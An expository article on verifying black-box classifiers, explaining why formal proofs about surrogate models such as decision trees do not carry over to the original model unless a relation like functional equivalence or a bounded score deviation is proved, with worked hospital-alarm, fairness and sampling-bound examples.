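# Surrogate models and directly learned interpretable models in the verification of black-box classifiers

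## Background: black-box classifiers, verification and surrogates

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A bank's classifier may label a loan application "grant" or "refuse", and a hospital's may label a set of vital signs "alarm" or "no alarm". Developers build most classifiers with machine learning, where an algorithm fits the function to past examples and nobody writes its rules by hand. The result is often a black box, meaning that it is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps it secret.

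A black-box classifier is hard to verify. One common response is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's outputs and study that instead. The surrogate may be a decision tree that fits on one page, which a person can read and a computer program can check completely. However, the black box stays in use, and it is not obvious that checking the surrogate establishes anything about the black box. Another response is to train a readable model on the original data and use it in place of the black box.

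### Classifiers and how they learn

Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe the usual set-up. An input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as age or heart rate. The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and known labels. Given a class of models, a learning algorithm picks one with a low error on these pairs. The choice of class largely determines whether people can understand the resulting model. Burkart and Huber give neural networks with one hidden layer as an example of a black-box class, and decision trees of depth 3 as an example of an interpretable class.

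A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a textbook tree that predicts from the weather whether someone will play tennis. The first question is about the outlook. If it is overcast, the answer is yes. If it is sunny, the next question is about humidity, and the answer is yes only when humidity is normal. If it is rainy, the next question is about wind, and the answer is yes only when the wind is weak. The tree has five paths from the first question (the root) to a final answer (a leaf), so it is equivalent to five if-then rules. When features are numbers, each question compares one of them with a threshold, so each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space on which the answer is constant.

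A tree ensemble combines many trees. In the voting ensembles that Gisolfi studies, each tree votes for one label and the ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. The trees in a random forest differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. In boosted ensembles, the trees contribute weighted scores. A person can read any single tree, but the ensemble's output depends on which leaf is active in every tree, and the number of possible combinations of leaves grows quickly with the number of trees.

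Neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, but few of them correspond to anything a doctor or a loan officer would recognise.

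### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two senses of "black box", a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. A model can be a black box in only one of these senses, like a five-line rule that a company keeps secret or a neural network with millions of weights that anyone can download. Which sense applies determines what kinds of check are possible.

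When a classifier's internals are hidden, an outsider can only submit inputs and record outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), for example, researchers planted flaws in some clinical models and had a language model audit them through queries alone. An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, and the auditor fitted a surrogate to each model's outputs. On test inputs, the surrogates' log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not) differed from those of the audited models by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. The study also included runs with access to the internals, so "black box" there referred to the auditor's access and not to the models' complexity.

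Queries alone can prove a claim about a classifier only when the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and the domain (the set of inputs that the claim covers) is finite and small. Covering every input takes eight queries with three yes/no features and more than a billion with thirty. With even one real-valued feature, no finite number of queries is enough without some prior knowledge of the function's form.

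A classifier that is too complex for anyone to read may still admit a complete proof, provided that the prover has the model file. Gisolfi objects that AI systems "are not actually black boxes", since they consist of discrete components about which a program can reason. A definition that Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys helps explain why this can be right. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given X's nature, cannot know all of the elements that matter for knowledge of the process. Opacity therefore depends on who or what is examining the process. An ensemble of several hundred trees may be opaque to a clinician, while a program that stores every threshold can compute with all of them.

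### Testing and verification

Testing samples inputs, whereas verification covers every input in a specified domain. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish the two using the idea of a witness, an input (or a pair of inputs) that violates the requirement. An audit searches for a witness, while verification aims to prove that none exists in the domain. An audit that finds no witness does not prove that none exists; as Gisolfi points out, it shows only that no failure appeared in many trials. A low error rate also does not show what the remaining errors look like.

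The standard way to verify a property of a classifier is to write the classifier as a set of logical constraints, add the negation of the property, and give both to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it derives a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds throughout the domain. For trees, such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs because the trees divide the domain into a finite number of boxes, each containing infinitely many points. Gisolfi illustrates the method with an ensemble of six trees and the claim that its votes never tie. The solver refuted the claim by finding a box in which the vote is three to three at every point, with the first feature between 0.057 and 0.201 and the second between −2.100 and −1.502.

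A counterexample or a proof can serve as a certificate, which is evidence for a claim in a form that someone else can check. They can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it, and a proof by going through the solver's deductions. Neither certificate shows that the classifier is accurate. Gisolfi states explicitly that formal methods cannot prove that a model will never make a wrong prediction. They prove properties that people have written down beforehand.

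### Three typical properties

The simplest kind of property is a safety rule: for every x in the domain D, if x meets condition A, then f(x) = c. Gisolfi checked six such rules on two tree ensembles that decide whether a bedside alert needs a physician, one trained on a doctor's labels and the other on a nurse's. One rule requires a high-severity advisory whenever blood oxygen is at or below 75 per cent. Another requires it when oxygen is at or below 85 per cent and the breathing rate exceeds 30. A claim of verification means little unless the domain is known, because the same rule can fail on one domain and hold on a smaller one. Over the unrestricted domain, which includes biologically impossible inputs such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic, neither ensemble satisfied any of the rules. When he narrowed the domain to small boxes around the 837 training samples, several rules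 held at suitable alarm thresholds.

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| < δᵢ for each feature i. The tolerances δᵢ might reflect sensor noise. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of that x, so it has to be repeated for each new input, such as the next patient's data.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. The original formulation by Dwork and colleagues (2012), which Vidal and Ferry restate, is ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all pairs x and x′, where d measures how different two people are and L is a constant. For a classifier that outputs plain labels, a common version requires f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. A counterexample is then a pair of inputs that violates this condition. Gisolfi took a ten-tree ensemble that predicts from census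 data whether someone earns more than $50,000, let only race and sex vary, and listed all counterexamples in which the vote shifted by at least six trees. In 1,386 of them the shift favoured white men over otherwise identical white women, and in 25 it favoured the women.

### Surrogates

To fit a surrogate g to an original model f, a developer chooses some inputs, asks f for its label on each, and trains g on those labels in place of the true ones. Vidal and Ferry write the task as a choice, from a class of readable models, of the g that minimises

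L(g, f) + λR(g),

where L measures disagreement with f, R measures complexity (the number of leaves, for instance) and λ sets how much agreement the developer will give up for a shorter model. The true labels play no part, so a good surrogate reproduces f's mistakes along with its successes.

Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, the share of inputs on which g and f agree, normally measured on a sample. Functional equivalence is a much stronger condition, requiring g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "empirical" if it need only agree with f on a finite set of instances, and "faithful" if it must reproduce f exactly over the whole space or a stated part of it. Most surrogates in common use are empirical.

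The idea of a surrogate dates back to work on neural networks in the 1990s. Vidal and Ferry name TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early methods for extracting rules or trees from a network. Later researchers used the same scheme under the name distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student need not be interpretable. Páez, for example, mentions a deep network that researchers compressed into a shallow one that was still a black box.

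TREPAN's trees are global surrogates, meant to imitate the network as a whole. A local surrogate imitates f only near a single input. The best-known example is LIME, which fits a small linear model around the decision being explained. Páez distrusts local methods, partly because repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation of the same decision, and prefers global surrogates such as short rule lists and sparse trees. He wants them to give lay users a basic grasp of how a system behaves, and he accepts some loss of accuracy for that. He also concedes that a small change in the training data can alter a split near the root of a tree and so change the entire tree.

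How accurate a surrogate must be depends on its use. Vidal and Ferry cite Sharma and colleagues (2021), who search a tractable surrogate for discriminatory inputs. A rough surrogate is enough for this, since two queries to the original can confirm or discard any suspicious pair. A surrogate used in a proof must meet a far stricter standard.

### Explaining a black box or using an interpretable model

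Rudin's argument depends on a distinction between two practices. In the first, developers keep the black box and build a second model afterwards to explain it. In the second, they constrain the model's form from the start so that it provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and comes in degrees. In the strict sense needed for the comparison with surrogates, a model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its full decision rule.

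Rudin's case against the first practice begins with the claim that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed perfectly with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its user cannot tell when. "Must" is too strong for surrogates in general, because some classifiers can be copied exactly. But Rudin's reasoning covers that case, since an exact and readable copy makes the black box redundant.

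A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race might imitate the model well on real records. She believes journalists wrongly concluded from such a surrogate that COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in American courts, depends on race. The problem is worst when verifying individual fairness, which involves comparing people who differ only in race. The surrogate may give them different predictions, while the original model cannot because it does not use race.

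### A running example

A hospital alarm with three yes/no inputs illustrates these ideas. The inputs are low oxygen (o), fast pulse (p) and fever (t), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The domain is all eight combinations.

- The original model f sounds the alarm when at least two of the three signs are present: f = 1 exactly when o + p + t ≥ 2.
- The surrogate g sounds it exactly when oxygen is low: g = o.
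- The property is "low oxygen always triggers the alarm": for every input in the domain with o = 1, the output is 1.

Here f is simple enough to write down. It stands in for a classifier that people cannot read or may not see.

### The argument in outline

The argument for directly learned interpretable models over certified surrogates has several steps. Rudin defends some of them, notably that it is redundant to have both a black box and a perfect copy of it, and that simple models are accurate on well-structured data. Most of the steps are matters of logic, but the claims about cost and accuracy are empirical and may hold for one task but not another.

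1. The classifier in use is the original model f. Anyone who says that the system is safe, robust or fair is making a claim about f.
2. A proof that the surrogate g has a property is a proof about g. It holds for f only if someone has also proved a suitable relation between the two models, and functional equivalence is the plainest such relation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which applies solvers to small circuits in language models, accepts a limit of this kind for its own surrogate-based proofs.
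3. High fidelity on a sample does not prove such a relation.
4. To prove it, one has to reason about f over the whole domain, which takes either f's internals or a query for every input. This can be as hard as verifying f directly.
5. If someone does prove functional equivalence, and g is readable, then g can replace f.
6. A directly learned interpretable model needs no proof of this kind, because the model that people check is the model in use.
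7. For many tasks such a model is cheaper to verify than a black box and about as accurate.

So for those tasks, people who need a proof are better off learning an interpretable model from the data and deploying it than keeping a black box and certifying a surrogate.

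## When a proof about the surrogate holds for the original

In the hospital alarm example, the surrogate g uses only oxygen, so a solver would prove that low oxygen always triggers its alarm. This property is false of the original model f, which the hospital runs. That model needs two of the three signs, so it does not trigger the alarm for a patient with low oxygen, a normal pulse and no fever.

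High fidelity does not rule this out. The models disagree on two of the eight inputs. With low oxygen alone, only g raises the alarm, and with a fast pulse and fever but normal oxygen, only f does. If each of these inputs occurs in 1 per cent of patients, fidelity is 98 per cent, yet the proof about g still does not prove that f follows the rule. It supports at most a statistical claim. Since g never breaks the rule, f can break it only where the two disagree, which is for at most 2 per cent of patients. Anyone able to query f could estimate how often f breaks the rule without using a surrogate.

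Wei, Nair and colleagues describe the same gap in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) when summarizing the case for interpretable models in high-risk settings. An explanation built afterwards is separate from the model that makes the predictions, so an unusual input may look harmless in the explanation but "truly cause havoc" in use. Gisolfi similarly complains that researchers in formal verification often simplify a model until it fits a popular formalism, and so verify an approximation of the system. He is not discussing surrogates fitted to outputs, but the logic is the same, because a solver's result applies only to the encoded model.

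### Exact reasoning about an inexact copy

*ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) looks for the "sufficient reasons" for a single decision. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the label whatever the other features are. When the classifier is too hard to encode in logic, the method uses a local surrogate, a small random forest fitted to the classifier's outputs near the input. It translates the forest into a logical formula that is true exactly when the forest outputs 1, and a solver then lists the sufficient reasons.

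One example is a neural network that predicts whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican or a Democrat from 16 yes/no votes. A forest of three trees agreed with the network on 91.66 per cent of inputs near one member's record. The solver found that two values are enough for the label "Democrat", a 0 on the physician fee freeze and a 0 on aid to El Salvador. This is correct for the forest, because two of its three trees then output "Democrat" whatever the other 14 votes are. The claim covers 2¹⁴ = 16,384 voting records, including one that differs from the member's on all 14 other votes. It is unknown whether the network labels all of them "Democrat". Across eight classification tasks, the forests' average agreement with the originals ranged from 82 to 99 per cent.

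Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, reviews this line of work cautiously. The solver's proof covers the surrogate alone, and the surrogate and the complex model agree near the input only "with high probability". He treats it as a conjecture that a rigorous explanation of the surrogate is also accurate enough for the complex model, and he notes that past work has not shown this in practice. He still sees promise in the approach.

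### Functional equivalence is enough for every property

If a proof shows that f(x) = g(x) for every x in the domain D, then any statement about inputs in D and their labels is true of both models or false of both, because it depends only on which label each input receives. Such statements include safety rules, local robustness, individual fairness on labels, and the share of a group that receives a given label. A proof or counterexample for one model therefore also holds for the other.

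Formal explanations of a surrogate also hold for the original if the two models give every input the same label. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines a set of features S as sufficient for the label of an input v if every x in the feature space that matches v on S gets the same label as v. This definition depends only on inputs and labels, so a forest equivalent to the network would have given Boumazouza and colleagues valid reasons for the network's decisions.

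The domain D must contain every input the property involves. A robustness claim about a patient near the edge of D also concerns neighbouring inputs, which may lie outside it. The problem is sharper for fairness. If D consists of the records of real loan applicants, it may not include an otherwise identical applicant of another race, so equivalence on D does not guarantee equivalence for that applicant.

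Equivalence is also the weakest relation that carries over every property. If the models differ on even one input x₀, then "the label of x₀ is g(x₀)" is a property that g has and f lacks. But people usually care about particular properties, for which a weaker relation may be enough. So a surrogate need not be equivalent to the original for a proof about it to apply to both, but someone must still have proved a relation between them that is strong enough to carry over the property in question.

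### Agreement where the property applies

A safety rule requires the label c for every input in D that meets some condition A. If g satisfies the rule and f agrees with g on all of those inputs, then f satisfies it too, even if the models disagree on other inputs. In the alarm example, the rule "low oxygen with a fast pulse triggers the alarm" applies to two inputs, and both models sound the alarm on each. The proof about g therefore holds for f, although the models disagree elsewhere.

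However, this relation saves no work for a single rule. Once g is known to output c throughout A, proving that f agrees with g on A means proving that f outputs c on A, which is the original rule applied to f. The same holds for local robustness, where g gives one label to a whole neighbourhood. Proving regional agreement can save work only when one proof serves several properties, or when g's labels vary within the region.

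### Close scores and a margin

Most classifiers compute a score first and then compare it with a threshold. Let F and G be the scores behind f and g, and let each model output 1 when its score is at least τ. Suppose someone has proved that |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D. If the proof about the surrogate shows that G(x) ≥ τ + ε for every x in A, then

F(x) ≥ G(x) − ε ≥ τ,

so f outputs 1 throughout A. The proof about g must therefore establish more than the label. With three or more labels, a gap of ε is not enough, because the winning score may fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. The winner then has to lead by more than 2ε.

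In the alarm example, let F = (o + p + t)/3 with a threshold of 0.5, which gives the same labels as before, and let G = o. The scores differ most, by 2/3, on the two inputs where the labels disagree. For a proof to transfer, G would have to be at least 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, but it never exceeds 1, so the margin test rejects the misleading proof. A closer surrogate with the score 0.4o + 0.3p + 0.3t stays within 1/15 of F on all eight inputs. When oxygen is low and the pulse is fast, its score is at least 0.7, above the required 0.57, so f must sound the alarm as well.

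Wei and colleagues study the quantity that ε has to bound, the largest deviation between two models over a set of all conceivable inputs. They measure it on scores because labels can only match or differ. They do this to compare a new model with a trusted reference model, and they warn that a large deviation need not mean danger, since one model may have learned a useful pattern that the other lacks. Similarly, a proof about the surrogate with enough margin also holds for f when the proved deviation is small, but a large deviation does not settle whether f has the property.

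*DeepAbstract* (2020) applies an error bound of this kind to neural networks. It merges clusters of similar units to make a smaller network, tracks the error this introduces at each layer, and widens the smaller network's output bounds by the accumulated error. The widened bounds provably contain those that an existing verifier, DeepPoly, would compute for the full network, so a guarantee that follows from them also holds for the original.

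### Properties of pairs

Individual fairness compares two inputs, and the surrogate can be wrong about both. Suppose that |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε on D, and that the surrogate's scores for any two similar people differ by at most κ. By the triangle inequality,

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ |F(x) − G(x)| + |G(x) − G(x′)| + |G(x′) − F(x′)| ≤ κ + 2ε.

So f satisfies the same requirement with the looser bound κ + 2ε. If κ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, a 2-point guarantee for the surrogate becomes a 12-point guarantee for the original. We cannot tighten the bound without further information, because F may be ε above G for one person and ε below it for the other.

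The loss matters most where the requirement is strictest. A short surrogate may leave out sex altogether. Then κ is zero for two people who differ only in sex. The surrogate looks perfectly fair, but f may score them up to 2ε apart. In the formulation by Dwork and colleagues, the permitted difference L · d(x, x′) shrinks to zero as two people become more alike. After transfer it is L · d(x, x′) + 2ε, which never falls below 2ε. To guarantee that f gives two people the same label, the surrogate's scores must both be at least ε above the threshold or both more than ε below it.

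### Errors on the safe side

A proof about a surrogate can hold for the original even when the two models differ widely, provided all the differences lie in one direction. Another surrogate for the alarm, h, sounds it only when oxygen is low and the pulse is fast. It disagrees with f on two of the eight inputs, as many as g does, but whenever h sounds the alarm, f does too. Any proof that h sounds the alarm throughout some region therefore also holds for f, whereas the same kind of proof about g can fail for f.

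The drawback is that a proof can fail for h even when the property holds for f. For a patient with low oxygen and fever but a normal pulse, f triggers the alarm but h does not. A solver that checks the rule "low oxygen with fever triggers the alarm" on h will report this patient as a counterexample, which is spurious because f satisfies the rule. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, one-sided approximations can prove that a property holds, but a failed attempt does not show whether it does.

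Researchers already use this relation to verify neural networks. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), the method merges units of a network N into a smaller network N̄ whose output is at least as high as N's on every input. If the property is that the output never exceeds a limit, and N̄ respects the limit, then so does N. When N̄ is too coarse, a refinement step undoes some of the merging and yields a network N̄′ with

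N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every x.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) proves the first kind of inequality, N(x) ≤ N̄(x), for operations that merge or delete hidden units.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) generalize the idea in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Their simplified network f̂ returns a set of possible outputs for each input x, which must contain the true output f(x) whenever x is in the input region. If none of the sets for that region includes a forbidden output, f never produces one there. To build f̂, they merge units whose values lie within similar bounds and replace constants in the next layer with intervals wide enough to cover the resulting error.

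The paper also states the transfer argument explicitly. A proof that the simplified network f̂ has the property is not enough on its own, so a complete proof must also show that f̂ over-approximates the original network f. An independent program could check both parts. The paper leaves the evaluation of this framework to later work.

Engineers build these simplified networks from f's own weights, so the containment follows from the construction. The networks are smaller than f but no easier for a person to read. A more typical surrogate, such as a decision tree trained on f's labels, has no such guarantee. Its errors may lie on either side and in unknown places, and showing that they all lie on the safe side would require reasoning about f over the whole region.

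### Averages and group rates

If f and g rarely disagree, a claim about an average that is true of the surrogate is approximately true of the original. Let δ be the true share of people on whom f and g disagree, which a sample can only estimate. The two models' accuracies then differ by at most δ, and so do their overall shares of positive labels. If a surrogate with δ = 0.02 approves 60 per cent of loan applications, the original approves between 58 and 62 per cent.

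The guarantee is much weaker for a small group. If the group A makes up a share s of the population, then

|P(f = 1 | A) − P(g = 1 | A)| ≤ P(f ≠ g | A) ≤ δ/s.

The second step holds because, at worst, every disagreement falls inside the group. With δ = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 loan applicants belong to a minority, and the surrogate g approves half of the minority and half of everyone else. The original model f disagrees with g on 200 applicants. In the worst case, all 200 are minority applicants whom g approves and f refuses, so f approves 300 of the 1,000, or 30 per cent. An auditor who relied on g would report equal approval rates, while the true gap is 20 points. At the same disagreement rate, the bound for a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

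If the disagreements were spread evenly, the group's rate would move by at most 2 points. An auditor can check whether they are by measuring disagreement within the group. But this requires f's labels for group members, which the auditor could use to estimate f's approval rate for the group directly.

### What equivalence leaves open

A proof of equivalence does not make the specification right. Marques-Silva's earlier survey describes a decision tree, adapted from one in the medical literature, for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. Formal analysis showed that it predicts the disease for any patient over five who lives in a rural area, even one with none of the symptoms the tree can test for. An exact copy would have the same fault, and an analyst could find it there, but only by checking the right property.

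Equivalent models can also reach their labels in different ways. One program can count the three alarm signs and compare the total with two, while another checks oxygen first and then the other signs. No property of inputs and labels distinguishes them. The difference matters for explaining the role of a particular unit in a network, or for editing it, but not for checking whether the alarm always sounds when it should. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explanation, points out that many incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Looking inside the network does not always show which explanation is right, because the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

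Two models that agree on a sample may still respond to different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on 3,270 questions with two possible answers. For each pair of models, they measured how well one model's log-odds between the answers predicted the other's. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared the resulting changes in log-odds. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. The first figure is high partly because both models tend to pick the right answer. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the log-odds was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. Among questions both models answered correctly, the changes could correlate more strongly than the log-odds.

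This evidence concerns partial agreement and does not count against equivalence. Nobody trained these models to imitate one another. A prompt with a sentence missing is also an input, so two models with identical scores on both the full and shortened prompts would have responded identically to every deletion.

Two models can agree on every label and still give different scores. One may give a patient a risk of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent, and both will sound the alarm at a threshold of 50 per cent. A doctor who sees the scores might treat the patient differently depending on which model is used. The labels may also stop agreeing when the hospital changes the threshold. Suppose a surrogate has a score of 1 when at least two signs are present and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.5, it gives the same labels as f. If the hospital lowers both thresholds to 0.3, f starts to sound the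 alarm for a single sign, because its score is then 1/3, while the surrogate still does so only for two or more. Proofs about scores, or about labels at several thresholds, therefore require a stronger relation than agreement on labels at one threshold.

### Surrogates that answer chosen questions

Some researchers would reject equivalence as the standard for a surrogate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a chosen set of questions about a system. The researcher specifies a distribution μ over questions, a class of admissible surrogates, and a measure D of how far the surrogate's answer is from the true one. The best surrogate e is the one with the lowest expected error,

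L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ.

The paper does not require a surrogate to agree with the network on every input. It holds that the right explanation of a network depends on what people want to know, so there is no single correct one. It does ask researchers to state their questions and report how much error remains.

The alarm's first surrogate does well by this standard for predicting how many alarms to expect. The two inputs on which g and f disagree are equally common, and the errors go in opposite directions, so the expected number of alarms is exactly the same. A hospital could use g to plan staffing, but it would be unwise to use it to decide whether patients with low oxygen are safe.

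L is an average, but verification requires a property to hold on every input, and a surrogate with a very low expected error can still be wrong about the one patient who matters. The framework can cover verification if μ puts all its weight on a single question, "does any input in D break the property?" But then, to know that the surrogate's answer is correct, someone has to answer the question for f or prove a relation between the models. Choosing fewer questions does not help either, because, as the paper observes, if some surrogate answers all the questions exactly, dropping questions can only enlarge the set of surrogates that answer the remaining ones exactly. For example, many models that predict the number of alarms correctly would disagree about low oxygen. The query-relative view is therefore compatible with the transfer argument, as long as nobody presents a surrogate chosen for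 one question as evidence on another.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) makes a related distinction in another field, the search for good designs when each real measurement is expensive. It separates proposing, which includes choosing what to try next, from certifying a conclusion. If only real measurements can certify, an error in the surrogate may waste measurements but "cannot corrupt a certificate", even if an adversary designed the surrogate. The paper also constructs a procedure that treats the surrogate's predictions as equivalent to real measurements. In a task with two candidates, this procedure certifies the wrong one with probability one, without any real measurements, because its confidence comes entirely from the surrogate's agreement with itself.

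A query to the original classifier f can settle whether a counterexample found on the surrogate g is real, but there is no such quick way to check that a proof about g also holds for f, because the proof covers inputs that nobody has submitted to f.

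## Why agreement on samples does not certify a surrogate

Developers usually report a surrogate's fidelity without proving any relation between the surrogate g and the original model f. A fidelity figure can support a statistical claim about how often the models disagree, but it does not show where they disagree, and a single disagreement can violate a safety rule.

### Measuring fidelity

A fidelity figure depends on which inputs the auditor tests. If they include the surrogate g's training inputs, the figure will tend to be too high, because g may have memorised the black box f's labels for them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) therefore used held-out data in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They extracted decision trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, with 404 patients for training and 174 for testing.

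Plain agreement can also look good when one label is rare. If f labels 12 per cent of patients "high risk", a surrogate that calls everyone "low risk" agrees with it 88 per cent of the time. For tasks with two labels, Bastani and colleagues therefore report the F₁ score,

F₁ = 2a / (2a + b),

where a is the number of inputs that both models label "high risk" and b is the number on which they disagree. The constant surrogate scores zero. On three public medical datasets, the F₁ scores of their extracted trees ranged from 0.842 to 0.997.

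When the models output probabilities, an auditor can compare those instead of the labels. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the disagreement as the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs drawn from a stated distribution μ, and estimates it with a sample mean. This distribution may differ from the one the developer used to fit the surrogate. Every fidelity figure depends on such a distribution, although many reports omit it.

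### What a sample can establish

Suppose f and g disagree on 2 per cent of patients, and an auditor tests 100 patients chosen at random. The chance that the models agree on all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, in which case the auditor would report perfect fidelity.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate after a clean test. If the true rate is q, the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5 per cent of tests would come out clean.

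| Random tests, all in agreement | Bound on the disagreement rate (95% confidence) | Possible disagreements among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. If the diabetes surrogate had matched the forest on all 174 test patients, the true disagreement rate could still have been 1.7 per cent.

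Most surrogates disagree with the original somewhere in the sample, which calls for a different bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the disagreement rate in a random sample of n inputs falls short of the true rate by more than γ. That chance is at most e^(−2nγ²). To keep it below ε, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (2γ²).

Statisticians call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because the estimate is within γ of the true value (approximately correct) with probability at least 1 − ε (probably). For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,000 samples. Halving γ quadruples that number, while making ε ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 samples.

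In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this bound to validate surrogates for neural networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as daily share prices. Their surrogate is a register automaton, a small machine that reads a sequence one value at a time and can store a few values for later comparison, so it can express rules such as "each peak is higher than the last". They set ε and γ to 0.05, draw 600 fresh sequences, and reject the automaton if it disagrees with the network on more than 30 of them. If it passes, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of sequences from the same distribution, though they state that acceptance is "not exact equivalence".

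Hong and colleagues also combine an exact proof about the surrogate with a statistical link to the original. Their algorithm decides exactly whether small changes to a given sequence can alter the automaton's label. With their settings, the combined guarantee is that on at least 89.5 per cent of sequences the automaton agrees with the network and keeps its own label under small changes. The confidence falls to 90 per cent because either of two statistical tests may have gone wrong. They add that the guarantee concerns the automaton, and the network may still change its label under some of the same small changes.

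Testing one candidate after another until one passes weakens a statistical guarantee further, because each test is another chance to accept a bad candidate. With up to ten candidates, the probability of error can be ten times as high. Hong and colleagues correct for this by making each test stricter, which at their settings requires about 460 more samples per candidate.

### Why queries alone cannot give certainty

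Suppose the classifier f takes 30 yes/no features, so that it has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, and the auditor knows nothing about its form. The auditor submits a million inputs, and f and the surrogate g agree on all of them. This result is equally consistent with f being identical to g and with f differing from g on just one of the remaining 1.07 billion inputs. However the auditor chooses the queries, they cannot rule out a disagreement unless they cover every input. If there is exactly one disagreement, a million random queries will miss it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

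At 1,000 queries per second, trying every input would take about 12 days with 30 features and about 37 million years with 60.

Knowing f's form can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. An auditor who knows that the hospital alarm sounds whenever the number of signs reaches a fixed threshold needs only two queries. If the alarm stays silent for one sign and sounds for two, the threshold is two, which also determines the output for every other input. Queries cannot reveal f's form, so the auditor has to learn it from the model file or from a trusted developer.

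### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

Even without sampling error, 100 per cent fidelity across the whole population does not imply functional equivalence. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with an example that has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂. In the population, x₁ follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The original model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The models agree on the whole population, so no sample from it, however large, will contain a disagreement. Yet for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the surrogate outputs 1 and the original outputs 0. The models disagree on half of the plane, all of it outside the population.

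If the law forbids the model to use feature x₂, the surrogate appears to comply, because a solver would prove that changing x₂ never changes the surrogate's label. In the original model, however, x₂ alone decides the label. Verifying individual fairness means changing one feature in this way.

A less extreme shift can also make a fidelity figure useless. In the alarm example, g and f disagree on two groups of patients, and fidelity is 98 per cent when each group makes up 1 per cent of the total. On a respiratory ward, one of these groups, patients with low oxygen alone, might make up 30 per cent, while the other stays at 1 per cent. If the hospital installed the alarm there, fidelity would fall to 69 per cent, although neither model had changed.

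An auditor who can bound the shift can also bound this effect. If no input becomes more than k times as common, the disagreement rate can grow at most k-fold. On the respiratory ward k is at least 30, so a 2 per cent disagreement rate could rise to 60 per cent or more. If the new population includes inputs that never occurred in the old one, no finite k exists. Even high fidelity on the new population would not make the surrogate a good guide to the task, because fidelity measures closeness to a model, not reliability, as *Faithful to What?* (2025) points out.

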